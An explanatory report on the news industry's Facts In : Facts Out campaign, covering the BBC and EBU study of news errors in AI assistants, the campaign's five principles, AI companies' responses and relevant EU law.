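# Facts In : Facts Out, the news industry's campaign on how AI systems report the news

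## What the campaign is and who is behind it

Facts In : Facts Out is an international campaign by news organisations that want AI companies to stop their products from distorting the news. Three industry associations lead it: the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) and FIPP, which represents magazine publishers. They announced it on 6 November 2025, about two weeks after the BBC and the EBU published a study of how four AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists found a significant issue, meaning a fault that materially affected the answer, in 45% of the responses. The campaign is part of a wider initiative, News Integrity in the Age of AI, which dates from May 2025 and is based on five principles for AI developers: consent, fair recognition, accuracy and attribution, plurality, and dialogue.

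An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Perplexity, that answers questions in its own words. When a user asks about a news story, the assistant often searches the web and writes an answer from several articles and from what its underlying model learned in training. The answer may or may not link to the articles. The assistant can introduce errors in many ways, such as using an outdated article, merging two reports, altering a quotation, or attributing a claim to an outlet that never made it.

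Liz Corbin, the EBU's director of news, and Vincent Peyrègne, then chief executive of WAN-IFRA, made the publishers' case against this in *World News Day* (2025), an opinion article for the annual event of that name. They consider such errors arguably worse than glaring deepfakes, because small, plausible mistakes are more likely to mislead. They also object that AI companies copy journalists' work without permission and redistribute it without credit or payment. An assistant could retell every article accurately without paying anyone for it, and the campaign's name refers only to accuracy.

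Trust is also a concern. At a United Nations side event in Geneva in July 2026, Luis Jiménez of the EBU's Eurovision News said that AI companies were placing themselves between newsrooms and audiences, so that audiences no longer saw bylines and editorial principles. A small but growing share of people get news from AI assistants. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of online news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, did so. The institute's 2026 figure was 10% of respondents, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

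### The three organisers

The EBU is an alliance of public service media, which are broadcasters with a public remit and usually public funding. In May 2025 it had 113 member organisations in 56 countries and 31 associates on other continents. It put their combined audience at more than one billion people. The EBU lobbies for its members and runs the Eurovision and Euroradio services, through which they exchange material.

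WAN-IFRA represents the press. It counts 3,000 news publishing companies and technology entrepreneurs in its network, along with 40 national publisher associations that represent 18,000 publications in 120 countries. FIPP began in France in 1925 as a club of magazine publishers. GXpress' *Groups merge to bring strength, share skills* (2025) lists The Economist, The New Yorker, Vogue and National Geographic among the brands of FIPP's members.

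FIPP merged into WAN-IFRA, another of the campaign's three organisers, on 1 January 2026, less than two months after the campaign began (WAN-IFRA, *Shaping the future of journalism*, 2026). The combined network includes more than 20,000 media brands and technology companies. FIPP said that it would keep its own identity and annual congress, and that its members would form a new community inside WAN-IFRA for consumer, lifestyle and special-interest media.

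The campaign lost Peyrègne, one of its two main spokespeople, at the same time. He had run WAN-IFRA since 2012, and WAN-IFRA (2025) had announced in August that Stig Ørskov would take over at the start of 2026. The other spokesperson, Corbin, spent 18 years at the BBC, where she edited its fact-checking service, Reality Check. Her speaker biography, Agor's *Events by Liz Corbin*, describes her as co-founder of both the initiative and the campaign, in partnership with WAN-IFRA.

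WAN-IFRA also receives support from companies it is petitioning. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sponsors WAN-IFRA's Newsroom AI Catalyst, a programme that helps publishers adopt AI. OpenAI supplied $1.5 million in credits for the use of its models and $500,000 to fund new groups of participants. Google, which makes Gemini, is paying for 150 two-year WAN-IFRA memberships for digital news providers. WAN-IFRA would therefore enter any talks as a business partner as well as a critic, but there is no sign that the money softened the demands. Five months after the OpenAI credits were announced, Peyrègne and Corbin wrote that "unsanctioned scraping is theft".

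### From a BBC study to a campaign

The research and the lobbying both started in February 2025. That month the BBC published its own study of how AI assistants handle news. Corbin and Peyrègne later said it found that half of the answers left out important details and made other key errors. The BBC and the EBU then invited broadcasters to a webinar, EBU's *News Integrity in the Age of AI* (2025), where Peter Archer, who directs the BBC's generative AI programme, was to recruit partners for a larger second round. Also in February, WAN-IFRA's Supervisory Board endorsed a joint initiative with the EBU on the same theme.

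The two associations announced the initiative on 5 May 2025 in Kraków, Poland, at the World News Media Congress, WAN-IFRA's main annual gathering. They proposed their five principles as the basis for a joint code of practice with technology companies. Delphine Ernotte, the EBU's president and head of France Télévisions, said that media, the public, policymakers and technology firms would have to collaborate to make AI work for everyone. Ladina Heimgartner, WAN-IFRA's president, wanted the parties to "come together at one table".

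The EBU then presented the larger study at its News Assembly in Naples on 22 October 2025. The BBC led the work and the EBU coordinated it. Journalists from 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants. The Toolkit, released with the study, describes what a good answer looks like and the errors that assistants make.

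Some later accounts give the wrong date for this study. *International media call for transparency from AI companies* (2026), Nhip Cau Tam Giao's repost of a Vatican News article by Alessandro Gisotti, gives its publication date as June 2025, as does Catholic Connect's *International Media Demand AI Giants to Stop Twisting the News* (2026). The mistake probably arose because the broadcasters collected the assistants' answers around that time. Radiodays Europe's conference write-up, *Facts In, Facts Out*, describes Radio France testers putting one of the questions to an assistant in May.

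The organisers published their principles in May, before the broadcasters had finished collecting answers, so the principles cannot have come from the international study. At most, the BBC's smaller study informed them. The October results gave the organisers a reason to campaign, and WAN-IFRA posted the invitation to join Facts In : Facts Out on 6 November.

### What the organisers say and what they ask of supporters

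The name comes from the idea that if assistants take in facts from trusted news providers, "facts must come out at the other end", as Peyrègne put it at the launch. Peyrègne said that at present they do not. Corbin said that AI was not yet a reliable source of news and that the industry was "not making that a priority". InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* has the fullest version of both statements.

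Both also took care to sound friendly. Peyrègne called the campaign an invitation to collaborate and said it was not about blame. Corbin said it was not about finger-pointing, and that the organisers wanted a meaningful dialogue with the technology companies. This tone contrasts somewhat with the announcement's opening lines, which describe a demand that AI systems stop distorting news. It is also much milder than the pair's article of six weeks earlier, which accused the companies of "falling far short of their responsibility to truth". The organisers may have chosen the friendlier tone because they want a negotiation.

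Supporters have five things to do, which FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* sets out in the same words as the trade press:

- endorse the five principles by writing to the organisers, and send a logo for them to display;
- use the background material and talking points on the campaign's website;
- pass the BBC and EBU study on to their own networks;
- seek dialogue with regulators and technology partners, and help others to have it;
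- post on social media under the hashtag #FactsInFactsOut.

The campaign requires little of its supporters. The organisers do not ask publishers to block AI companies' web crawlers, withhold content, refuse licensing deals or go to court. A publisher that already sells its archive to an AI company could sign without changing anything it does. These limited demands make it easier to assemble a broad coalition. Corbin's stated hope was that AI companies would deal with the problem urgently "if enough organisations endorse" the campaign. On that theory, the number of endorsers is the campaign's main source of pressure.

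### Publicity since the launch

Most of the known promotion has been through channels run by the organisers or their close allies. The EBU devoted an episode of its Eurovision News Podcast to the campaign. In the episode, Eurovision News Spotlight's *Scraped and stripped*, the presenter Giles Gibson visits the BBC's London headquarters to hear about its research on AI assistants and looks at how AI companies collect publishers' content. At Radiodays Europe, a radio industry conference, Matthieu Rawolle and Emilie de Schaetzen of the EBU presented the study with Florent Latrive, deputy director of news at Radio France. The audience heard an appeal to endorse the principles.

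Vatican media covered the campaign in January 2026. Gisotti's article for Vatican News repeats the five principles and the launch statements. Other Catholic outlets passed it on, including the Vietnamese site Nhip Cau Tam Giao and, in England, the Diocese of Hallam, in *International media call for transparency from AI companies*. The coverage is less independent than it may look, because Vatican Radio is a founding member of the EBU, as the article mentions.

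General newspapers had already published the September opinion article. The Manila Bulletin, a Philippine daily, ran it as *You deserve the truth, not AI's interpretation of it* (2025). But the article appeared before the campaign had its name, and it promoted only the principles.

The organisations that chose the name have used it unevenly since the launch. WAN-IFRA's annual report covers News Integrity in the Age of AI and goes through November 2025 event by event, but does not mention Facts In : Facts Out. At the Geneva event in July 2026, eight months after the launch, the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies on the accuracy of news. Its formal request to the UN process was that governments recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI rules, which would not obviously help newspapers or magazines. Advanced Television's account of the event cites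 the 2025 study but not the campaign, so it is unclear whether the EBU was acting under the campaign's name.

### Who has joined

The clearest list of backers is for the May 2025 principles. The EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) names four endorsers: the North American Broadcasters Association (NABA), the Latin American news alliance Alianza Informativa Latinoamericana (AIL), the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union (ABU) and FIPP. By November, FIPP had become one of the campaign's three leaders. According to WAN-IFRA's annual report, FIPP was already among those launching the initiative in May, which does not match the EBU's account from the time. The other three endorsers do not appear in the November launch texts.

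| Organisation | Principles, May 2025 | Campaign, November 2025 | Membership given in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Co-author | Leader | 113 members and 31 associates |
| WAN-IFRA | Co-author | Leader | 3,000 companies; 40 associations with 18,000 publications |
| FIPP | Endorser | Leader | No figure |
| ABU | Endorser | Not named | More than 250 members |
| AIL | Endorser | Not named | 22 television stations |
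| NABA | Endorser | Not named | No figure |

The same press release opens with the claim that "thousands of public and private news media" had joined, and news reports such as The Star's *AI developers should counter misinformation and protect fact-based news* (2025) repeated it. Further down, the EBU explains that the six organisations together "represent thousands" of broadcasters and publishers. The figure is therefore a count of the umbrella bodies' members, not of outlets that signed up individually. The EBU, ABU and AIL have a little over 400 member broadcasters in total, including any counted more than once, so the thousands must come almost entirely from the publishers' side. A newspaper in WAN-IFRA's network is counted whether or not it supports the principles or knows about them.

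An association's backing still counts, because associations exist partly to take positions for their members. WAN-IFRA's Supervisory Board, whose members came from 48 countries as of May 2025, voted for the initiative. But this support differs from that of an editor or chief executive who decides to sign.

There is very little public record of individual broadcasters or publishers endorsing the November campaign in their own right. The launch texts from FIPP and InPublishing name none, and neither does later coverage. Two other groups could be mistaken for signatories. The 22 broadcasters in the 2025 study, including ARD, Rai, Radio France and the American network NPR, contributed journalists to the research, which did not commit them to any demands. WAN-IFRA also reports that more than 1,000 news brands supported World News Day 2025, but that was a general celebration of journalism. Individual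 endorsers may still exist. The organisers asked for logos to be sent to them directly, so the most likely place for a list is the campaign's own website, and a publisher could have signed up without announcing it.

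## What the campaign demands of AI companies

Each principle is a sentence or two long, and the organisers rewrote all five between May and November 2025. The table shows the EBU's May wording beside the campaign version published by FIPP. The campaign version presents the five principles as ones that AI developers "must respect".

| Principle | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Use in "Generative AI models and tools" only with the originator's authorisation | Use in "AI tools" only with the originator's authorisation |
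| Fair recognition | The value of news must be "fairly recognized" when it benefits third parties | Its value "must be recognised" when third parties use it |
| Accuracy and attribution | The original source must be "apparent and accessible to citizens" | The original source must be "visible and verifiable" |
| Plurality | Drawing on many news media "will deliver significant benefits for AI-driven tools" | AI systems "should reflect the diversity of the global news ecosystem" |
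| Dialogue | "We invite" companies to "enter a formal dialogue" | Companies "must engage openly" with media organisations |

### The principles in practice

Consent would probably require the biggest change. To use an article, an AI company would need permission from the originator, meaning the organisation that first published it. The two main uses are training, in which a developer feeds text to a model while building it, and retrieval, in which a finished assistant fetches an article to answer a question. The May wording covers both because it mentions models as well as tools. The November wording mentions only tools, but the organisers are unlikely to have given up on training. Six weeks earlier, in the article that the Manila Bulletin ran, Corbin and Peyrègne wrote that AI systems "must not be trained on news content without permission".

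It is not always obvious whose permission an AI company needs. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) describes an answer in which Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies. RTBF presumably could not have licensed the agencies' text to Perplexity.

Outsiders can sometimes detect retrieval, because the answer may link to the article, but training is much harder to detect. In a Hungarian lawsuit, the web publisher Like Company accused Google of using its articles both to train Gemini's models and to answer users' questions. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the EU's Court of Justice, found nothing to support the training claim but presumed that the chatbot had used the articles in its answers.

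The organisers do not define "fair recognition", which could mean money, credit or both. Corbin and Peyrègne asked for fair compensation in September, but neither official version of the principles mentions payment. The vaguer term may suit a coalition that includes both publicly funded broadcasters and publishers that depend on sales and advertising. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, already offers publishers money and credit through a chatbot that draws on about 12,000 vetted sources. The chatbot cites publishers in each answer and shares revenue with them, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*. Anyone can check whether an assistant gives credit, but payments are usually confidential, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether they were fair.

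The principle on accuracy and attribution has only one specific requirement in both versions, which is about sources. It does not require answers to be accurate. "Verifiable" is the stricter of the November terms, because a link to a broadcaster's home page makes the source visible but does not let a reader confirm the claim. To comply, a company would have to link each important claim to a page that supports it. This is the easiest principle to check, because anyone can open the links and read the pages.

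The demand for plurality changed the most, from a selling point for AI companies in May to something their systems should deliver by November. To meet it, an assistant would have to draw on outlets from a wider range of countries, languages and owners. A researcher could ask the same questions in several languages and count the outlets cited, but the organisers have not said what mix would be diverse enough. Plurality also conflicts with some of their other aims, because the range of sources narrows when publishers withhold consent or when an assistant relies on a list of vetted outlets like NewsGuard's.

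To check whether companies follow the dialogue principle, an outsider could look for announced talks and, eventually, a published set of shared standards. The November wording is firmer because companies "must" now take part, but it omits the word "formal" and the joint code of practice that the EBU proposed in May. A company could therefore argue that it had engaged openly after holding a few friendly meetings.

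### Requests in the study's foreword

In the foreword to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), Archer, of the BBC, and Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director-general, make more specific demands. They want developers to reduce errors quickly, above all in accuracy and sourcing, and to publish their results regularly for each language and market. With separate figures, a company could not hide poor performance in Czech or Georgian behind a good average. Outsiders could also follow progress without recruiting journalists in 18 countries to read answers.

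Archer and De Tender also want publishers to control whether and how assistants use their content. If a publisher allows this use, the two ask for citations in an agreed format with prominent links to the original. In February 2025, the BBC had already called for publisher control and for companies to disclose the scale of their errors, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds 'significant issues' over accuracy of AI responses*.

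On regulation, Archer and De Tender prefer industry-led solutions but want policymakers to urgently consider how to improve news content in assistants. They list the prominence of trusted public service content as a matter for regulators, which is in some tension with plurality. They also ask developers to do more to warn users that answers may contain errors.

### How the Toolkit defines accuracy

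The Toolkit, by Yezza and colleagues, supplies the detail on accuracy that the principles lack. It divides a good answer into four components: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing. It then lists 38 ways answers go wrong, 14 of which involve sourcing.

Under the checklist, an accurate answer must match both the known facts and the source that the assistant cites. An answer can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. Copilot had reported a 2023 CBC article correctly, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and NATO had 32 members. The checklist therefore requires facts to be up to date. It also covers the order of events, cause and effect, and relations between people or institutions. The standard for direct quotations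 is stricter, requiring the exact words in the same order, attributed to the right speaker.

An example of misleading attribution of opinion shows how an evaluator would apply the scheme. The Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Gemini replied that critics, "including SVT and other news sources", argued that Orbán's reforms had systematically undermined democratic institutions. An evaluator would first ask whether this was fact or opinion. It was opinion, and Gemini had correctly presented it as the view of critics. The evaluator would then ask whether the named critic held that view. SVT's evaluator said that SVT had not criticised Orbán, and called the response "deeply troubling". A fact-check limited to Hungarian politics would have missed this error. To fix it, Gemini would have had to name whoever did make the criticism,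 or leave SVT out.

Some of the criteria depend on judgement, as Yezza and colleagues acknowledge for sources with weak editorial control. The Toolkit also counts a citation to a paywalled page as a fault, because readers cannot easily check it. This is in tension with the publishers' business, since an assistant that paid a newspaper for its articles and linked to them accurately could still lose marks if the newspaper charged readers for access.

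### The case for the demands

The campaign's best argument is that news organisations suffer for errors they did not make. Archer and De Tender cite BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that the BBC surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and that 35% agreed the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. People also blame the technology, with 36% saying that AI providers should ensure the quality of answers, compared with 23% who said that news providers should carry responsibility for content under their name. These answers concern a hypothetical error, and people may react differently to a real one, if they notice it.

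When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as a serious report. Gemini also changed the wording of a quotation and linked to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. A reader who trusted the answer would have believed that Radio France had reported something crude and strange as news. Gemini also attributed links that had never existed to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on a sensitive subject.

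Readers could catch many such errors by opening the sources, so the campaign's case is stronger if they seldom do. The evidence is mixed. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists that covered a Reuters Institute report. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, which covers the same report, gives 4% for chatbots and 19% for search engines, but the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom do not use chatbots for news. Since about 10% do, the 4% and 42% figures are probably the same result with different denominators. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure from a UK survey for the publishers' association AOP, in which only one in four ChatGPT users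 said they clicked through to links.

So "rarely" is too strong, at least for people who regularly get news this way, but most of them do not routinely check. They also do not find it easy to spot errors on their own. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, just 24% of Americans who got news from chatbots said it was easy to tell what was true.

### Three objections

The demands cover both accuracy and the publishers' commercial interests. These are separate issues, since a company could pay for every article and still misquote it. Other publishers' groups have combined the same aims. News/Media Alliance's *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for example, covers intellectual property as well as quality and integrity. Publishers have considerable money at stake. Archer and De Tender note that the Financial Times had reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search,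 and the AOP study put the average loss of referral traffic at 7.1%.

The publishers' best reply is that control over content would help them enforce accuracy. A licence can require working links, exact quotations and prompt corrections. If an AI company takes articles without a licence, the publisher has no contract to enforce. Reporting also costs money, and assistants will have less reliable material to summarise if nobody pays for it. These are reasonable arguments for licensing, but they do not show that accuracy depends on payment. AI companies could fix misquotations now and argue about fees separately, and the principles do not tie payment to fewer errors.

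Requiring consent could also make answers worse. If reputable publishers refuse permission, assistants may rely on whatever sources remain. The Toolkit gives examples of answers that used poor sources. ChatGPT relied on a Reddit thread to explain support for the far-right AfD party in eastern Germany. Gemini cited a promotional site that publishes AI-generated news posts and, in an answer about Greenland, a conversation with Gemini itself. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use their own reporting where possible, so assistants already choose poor sources even when asked to use better ones. These examples do not show how much worse the answers would become if publishers withdrew.

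The organisers can reply that they want publishers to have the right to decide whether AI companies use their content, and that they are seeking agreements, not a boycott. Public service media in particular exist to reach the public. But publishers could still refuse, and smaller AI companies may not be able to afford licences. The more publishers refuse, the greater the danger that AI systems will rely on propaganda sites and content farms, which would have every reason to give permission.

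The principles also contain no error threshold, deadline or penalty. The foreword includes a call to "act now" but no date. The organisers could fairly answer that they meant the principles to open a negotiation over such details, and that publishing results would create some pressure in the meantime. They could use the study's measure to set a threshold, such as a maximum share of answers with a significant issue, but the companies would first have to accept the journalists' ratings.

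This objection still largely holds. A company can endorse all five principles without committing to a measurable improvement. The EBU's call in Geneva in July 2026 for enforceable accountability did not change this. At the same event, Advanced Television reports, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation asked that developers prove that systems affecting children are safe and accurate before release. The EBU's formal request included no such test for news.

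### Consent and EU copyright law

The campaign wants AI companies to get publishers' permission before using their content, which may be more than EU law requires. Training a model usually involves copying texts into a dataset, which is generally illegal without a licence unless an exception applies, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Anyone with lawful access to a text may copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has expressly opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on its website.

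Lawyers dispute whether this exception covers generative AI. Some argue that training falls within the definition because it is a form of automated text analysis. Opponents reply that legislators in 2019 were not thinking of systems whose output competes with the texts they learned from. They also cite the "three-step test" in copyright law, under which an exception must be limited to special cases and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm rights holders. Szpunar considered both arguments in the Like Company case and concluded that training involves copying, but that the three-step test gives no reason to exclude it from the exception. He also advised the Court not to rule on training in this case, since there was no evidence that Google had used the company's articles for it.

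Retrieval raises a different question because the directive gives press publishers a separate right over the online use of their publications. Chatbots that fetch and reuse articles in real time may infringe this right in certain circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Advocate General's opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) identifies those circumstances as answers that let readers skip the article and scraping that bypasses a paywall. Anyone may still use the facts themselves.

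Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the adviser's opinion as a defeat for Google. It is at most a partial victory for the campaign. If the Court agrees, publishers will have a legal basis for demanding permission for some chatbot answers, but they will have to opt out to prevent their work from being used in training. An assistant that reported a story's facts in new words might not need permission. The opinion does not bind the judges, who heard the case in March 2026 and are still deliberating, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

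A ruling for publishers might not bring them much money or control, and a right to refuse would be of little use to those that cannot afford to exercise it. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by multinationals, without settling the questions of creators' consent and how to share the revenue. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's reasoning assumes publishers can bargain with AI companies, though no competition authority has found that they can.

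## How AI companies and EU authorities have responded

There is no known public reply to the campaign from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Perplexity, which make the four assistants in the 2025 study. A company could have replied privately or in a language other than English. All four have spoken about errors or their relations with publishers, and have taken steps relevant to the five principles. They had commercial and legal reasons for those steps, and there is no evidence that the campaign prompted any of them. The European Commission's main action in this area, a competition inquiry into Google, is about control and payment, not accuracy.

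### What the companies said about the study

The companies had a chance to respond on 22 October 2025, when the study came out. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) named Facts In : Facts Out that day, two weeks before the organisers invited others to join. Reuters asked the companies to comment on the findings, but its story, as The Express Tribune (2025) ran it, includes only their earlier statements. DW also used an earlier OpenAI statement, and Karadeglija's (2025) report for The Canadian Press, *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*, had no company comment. Some of the companies may have replied after these stories ran.

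OpenAI argues that ChatGPT leads people to publishers' work. In a statement it gave the BBC in February 2025, which DW later used, the company said it helped 300 million weekly users "discover quality content through summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". This would meet the campaign's demand for attribution if the links supported the claims, but a few months later the journalists found significant sourcing issues in 24% of ChatGPT's answers.

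OpenAI also pays some publishers. Several of its licensing deals centre on showing and citing their articles in ChatGPT's answers, according to Digiday's *Perplexity’s new ‘trust and transparency’ pitch does little to win over publishers*. Such deals give OpenAI the publisher's consent and give the publisher credit and money, so they partly meet three of the campaign's principles. But the campaign did not start the practice. The Associated Press signed its first licence with OpenAI in 2023, two years before the organisers wrote their principles. In 2026 the two agreed a further licence for the agency's US elections data, which could make ChatGPT more accurate on that subject. The New York Times, by contrast, has spent $20 million suing OpenAI.

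Microsoft has said little publicly about errors. Before the study, it and OpenAI had both said they were trying to stop their models from hallucinating, or generating false or misleading information. Reducing hallucinations would help, but it would not fix every fault the journalists found. Copilot's wrong answer about NATO's membership, for instance, came from an outdated article, so Microsoft would also have to make Copilot detect when its sources are old.

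Microsoft has done more about payment. Since October 2024 it has paid publishers including Reuters, Axel Springer, Hearst and the Financial Times for content in Copilot Daily, a spoken news summary. In February 2026 it launched a Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers can license their work for use in AI products. Both relate to the campaign's calls for consent and fair recognition, though Copilot Daily began a year before the campaign.

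Google's Gemini had the highest rate of significant sourcing issues, at 72% of its answers. Google's only response in the Reuters story was an existing statement on Gemini's website welcoming feedback that could improve the product.

Google has since moved further on control and money. In June 2026 it accepted the need for a "new value exchange" with publishers and was exploring new kinds of AI partnership, according to *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026). This is close to what the campaign calls fair recognition, but Google wrote it in a policy paper on AI governance in the United States. The paper also proposed an independent regulatory body.

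In the same month, Google announced that publishers could opt out of its AI search features, including AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above its search results. The announcement came as UK regulators ordered Google to let publishers restrict the use of their content, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Google planned to test the opt-out in the UK before extending it worldwide. The opt-out gives publishers without a licensing deal some control, but it falls short of the campaign's consent principle because publishers have to object instead of AI companies asking them first. It also covers only AI features in Google Search, whereas the journalists tested Gemini, a separate assistant.

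### Perplexity's offer to publishers

Perplexity was the only one of the four with an accuracy figure in the Reuters story. The company claimed on its website that one of its "Deep Research" modes scored 93.9% for factuality. The test was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. An assistant could do well on it and still credit a claim to the wrong newspaper. The mode also researches a question at much greater length than the free version the journalists used. Perplexity gave a single figure, while Archer and De Tender had asked for separate results for each language and market.

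Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, conceded at an advertising technology event on 28 May 2026 that AI companies "have not always earned publishers' trust". Chan said Perplexity wanted its answers to be "accurate and verifiable", with citations and links to sources. The campaign also uses the word "verifiable", but this may be a coincidence, since the word is common and Digiday's account of the speech does not mention the campaign.

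In July 2024 Perplexity began sharing advertising revenue with partner publishers, who include Der Spiegel, The Independent and Time. In August 2025 it added a share of subscription revenue through Comet Plus. In March 2026 it started a licensing programme, "premium sources", for research that its AI agent can clearly cite and trace. The first suppliers were in health and finance, and Chan said that news suppliers would follow later in the year.

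Many publishers doubt the offer. CNN sued Perplexity on the day of Chan's speech, and The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and Dow Jones had already sued it. The BBC had threatened legal action in June 2025, accusing Perplexity of reproducing its content "verbatim" without permission. Broadcasters were collecting answers for the study that same month, so the BBC was helping to assess Perplexity's product while in dispute with the company. Perplexity still had the lowest rate of significant issues of the four assistants.

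Publishing executives have also told Digiday that Perplexity's bots ignore instructions not to copy their sites, which the company denies. One media executive dismissed deals with a few publishers as "a PR strategy", but thought Perplexity had moved further than Google. Another, whose company belongs to the partner programme, saw no reason to doubt Perplexity's sincerity. The programme gives its members some recognition, but it does not resolve the issue of consent if Perplexity uses other publishers' articles without asking.

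### The EBU's talks with technology companies

In the study's foreword, Archer and De Tender wrote that the EBU "is talking to Big Tech companies on behalf of its members". They did not name the companies or say what they were discussing. They then invited the companies into a formal dialogue, so the existing talks were presumably informal. The EBU (2025) had first invited technology platforms to talk five months earlier.

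The best public evidence of contact since then is a conference in Brussels on 25 March 2026, which brought together 200 senior decision-makers from public service media, according to EBU's *AI Forum 2026* (2026). Chan gave a talk called "AI that earns Trust". Google Cloud and the chipmaker Nvidia also sent speakers, but the speaker list includes nobody from OpenAI or Microsoft. Corbin and Archer were on the programme, so leading figures from the campaign and the study appeared at the same event as two of the four companies.

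The forum was mostly about how broadcasters can use AI. The Google Cloud speaker, for instance, spoke on "Delivering Value with AI for Media & Entertainment". In its public account, the EBU reports no pledge on news accuracy and no agreement on the principles. Only members can read its full summary, so the companies may have said more than has been made public. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book critical of the industry, urged the broadcasters to be prudent in dealing with technology companies.

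At WAN-IFRA's 2026 congress in Marseille, Pedro Pina of YouTube, which Google owns, said YouTube was developing a way for publishers to put videos behind their paywalls. This would help publishers earn money from video, but it is unrelated to how Gemini reports the news.

The EBU's clearest agreement with an AI company is with Nvidia. The trade publication IBC reports that the two are developing cloud infrastructure and AI services for public service media that comply with European privacy rules. Nvidia makes none of the four assistants, and the partnership does not deal with accuracy. The partnership suggests that the EBU can reach agreements with technology companies when it is also a customer. The makers of the assistants have less to gain from the principles, which would mostly raise their costs and limit what they can do.

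### What EU law requires

When the study came out, the EBU said it and its members were urging EU and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. It did not specify which provisions the companies were breaking. None of the most relevant rules, shown in the table, imposes a general duty on an assistant to report the news accurately.

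| Rules | Main requirement | Who must comply | Duty of accuracy for news answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks to society | Very large platforms and search engines | No, but frequent errors could count as a risk |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclose the use of AI | AI providers, and organisations that publish AI-generated text | No |
| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Give media outlets a warning and a chance to reply before restricting their content | Very large platforms | No |
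| Competition law | Do not abuse a dominant position | Dominant companies | No |

The Digital Services Act is probably the most useful law for the campaign. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. Their owners must assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to media pluralism, public debate and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Google Search is one of these services, so the duty extends to AI Overviews. A standalone chatbot comes under these rules only if the Commission designates it.

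In May 2024, a year before the organisers published their principles, the Commission used the act to order Microsoft to hand over information about the AI features in its search engine, Bing. It suspected that Microsoft had not dealt properly with risks such as hallucinations. The act does not let regulators fine a company for a single misquotation, but the EBU could argue that similar errors in 18 countries amount to a systemic risk. This would be a better use of the study than complaining about individual answers.

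The AI Act's transparency rules require companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has also applied to AI-generated text published to inform the public, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). An organisation that publishes such text must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. *The EU's AI labelling deadline is Wednesday* (2026), from the trade newsletter Comms With AI, gives the date as 2 December instead, perhaps because of a transition period for some of the duties.

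This rule may affect newsrooms more than the companies the campaign addresses, because a chatbot's answer to one user is not obviously a publication. An assistant could also comply fully with Article 50 and still give wrong answers. The AI Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and answering questions about the news is not on its list of high-risk uses.

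The EU's data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. A politician could use it to challenge a claim that an AI system invented about them. The law protects people, not organisations, so it would not have helped the broadcaster SVT when Gemini wrongly counted it among Orbán's critics.

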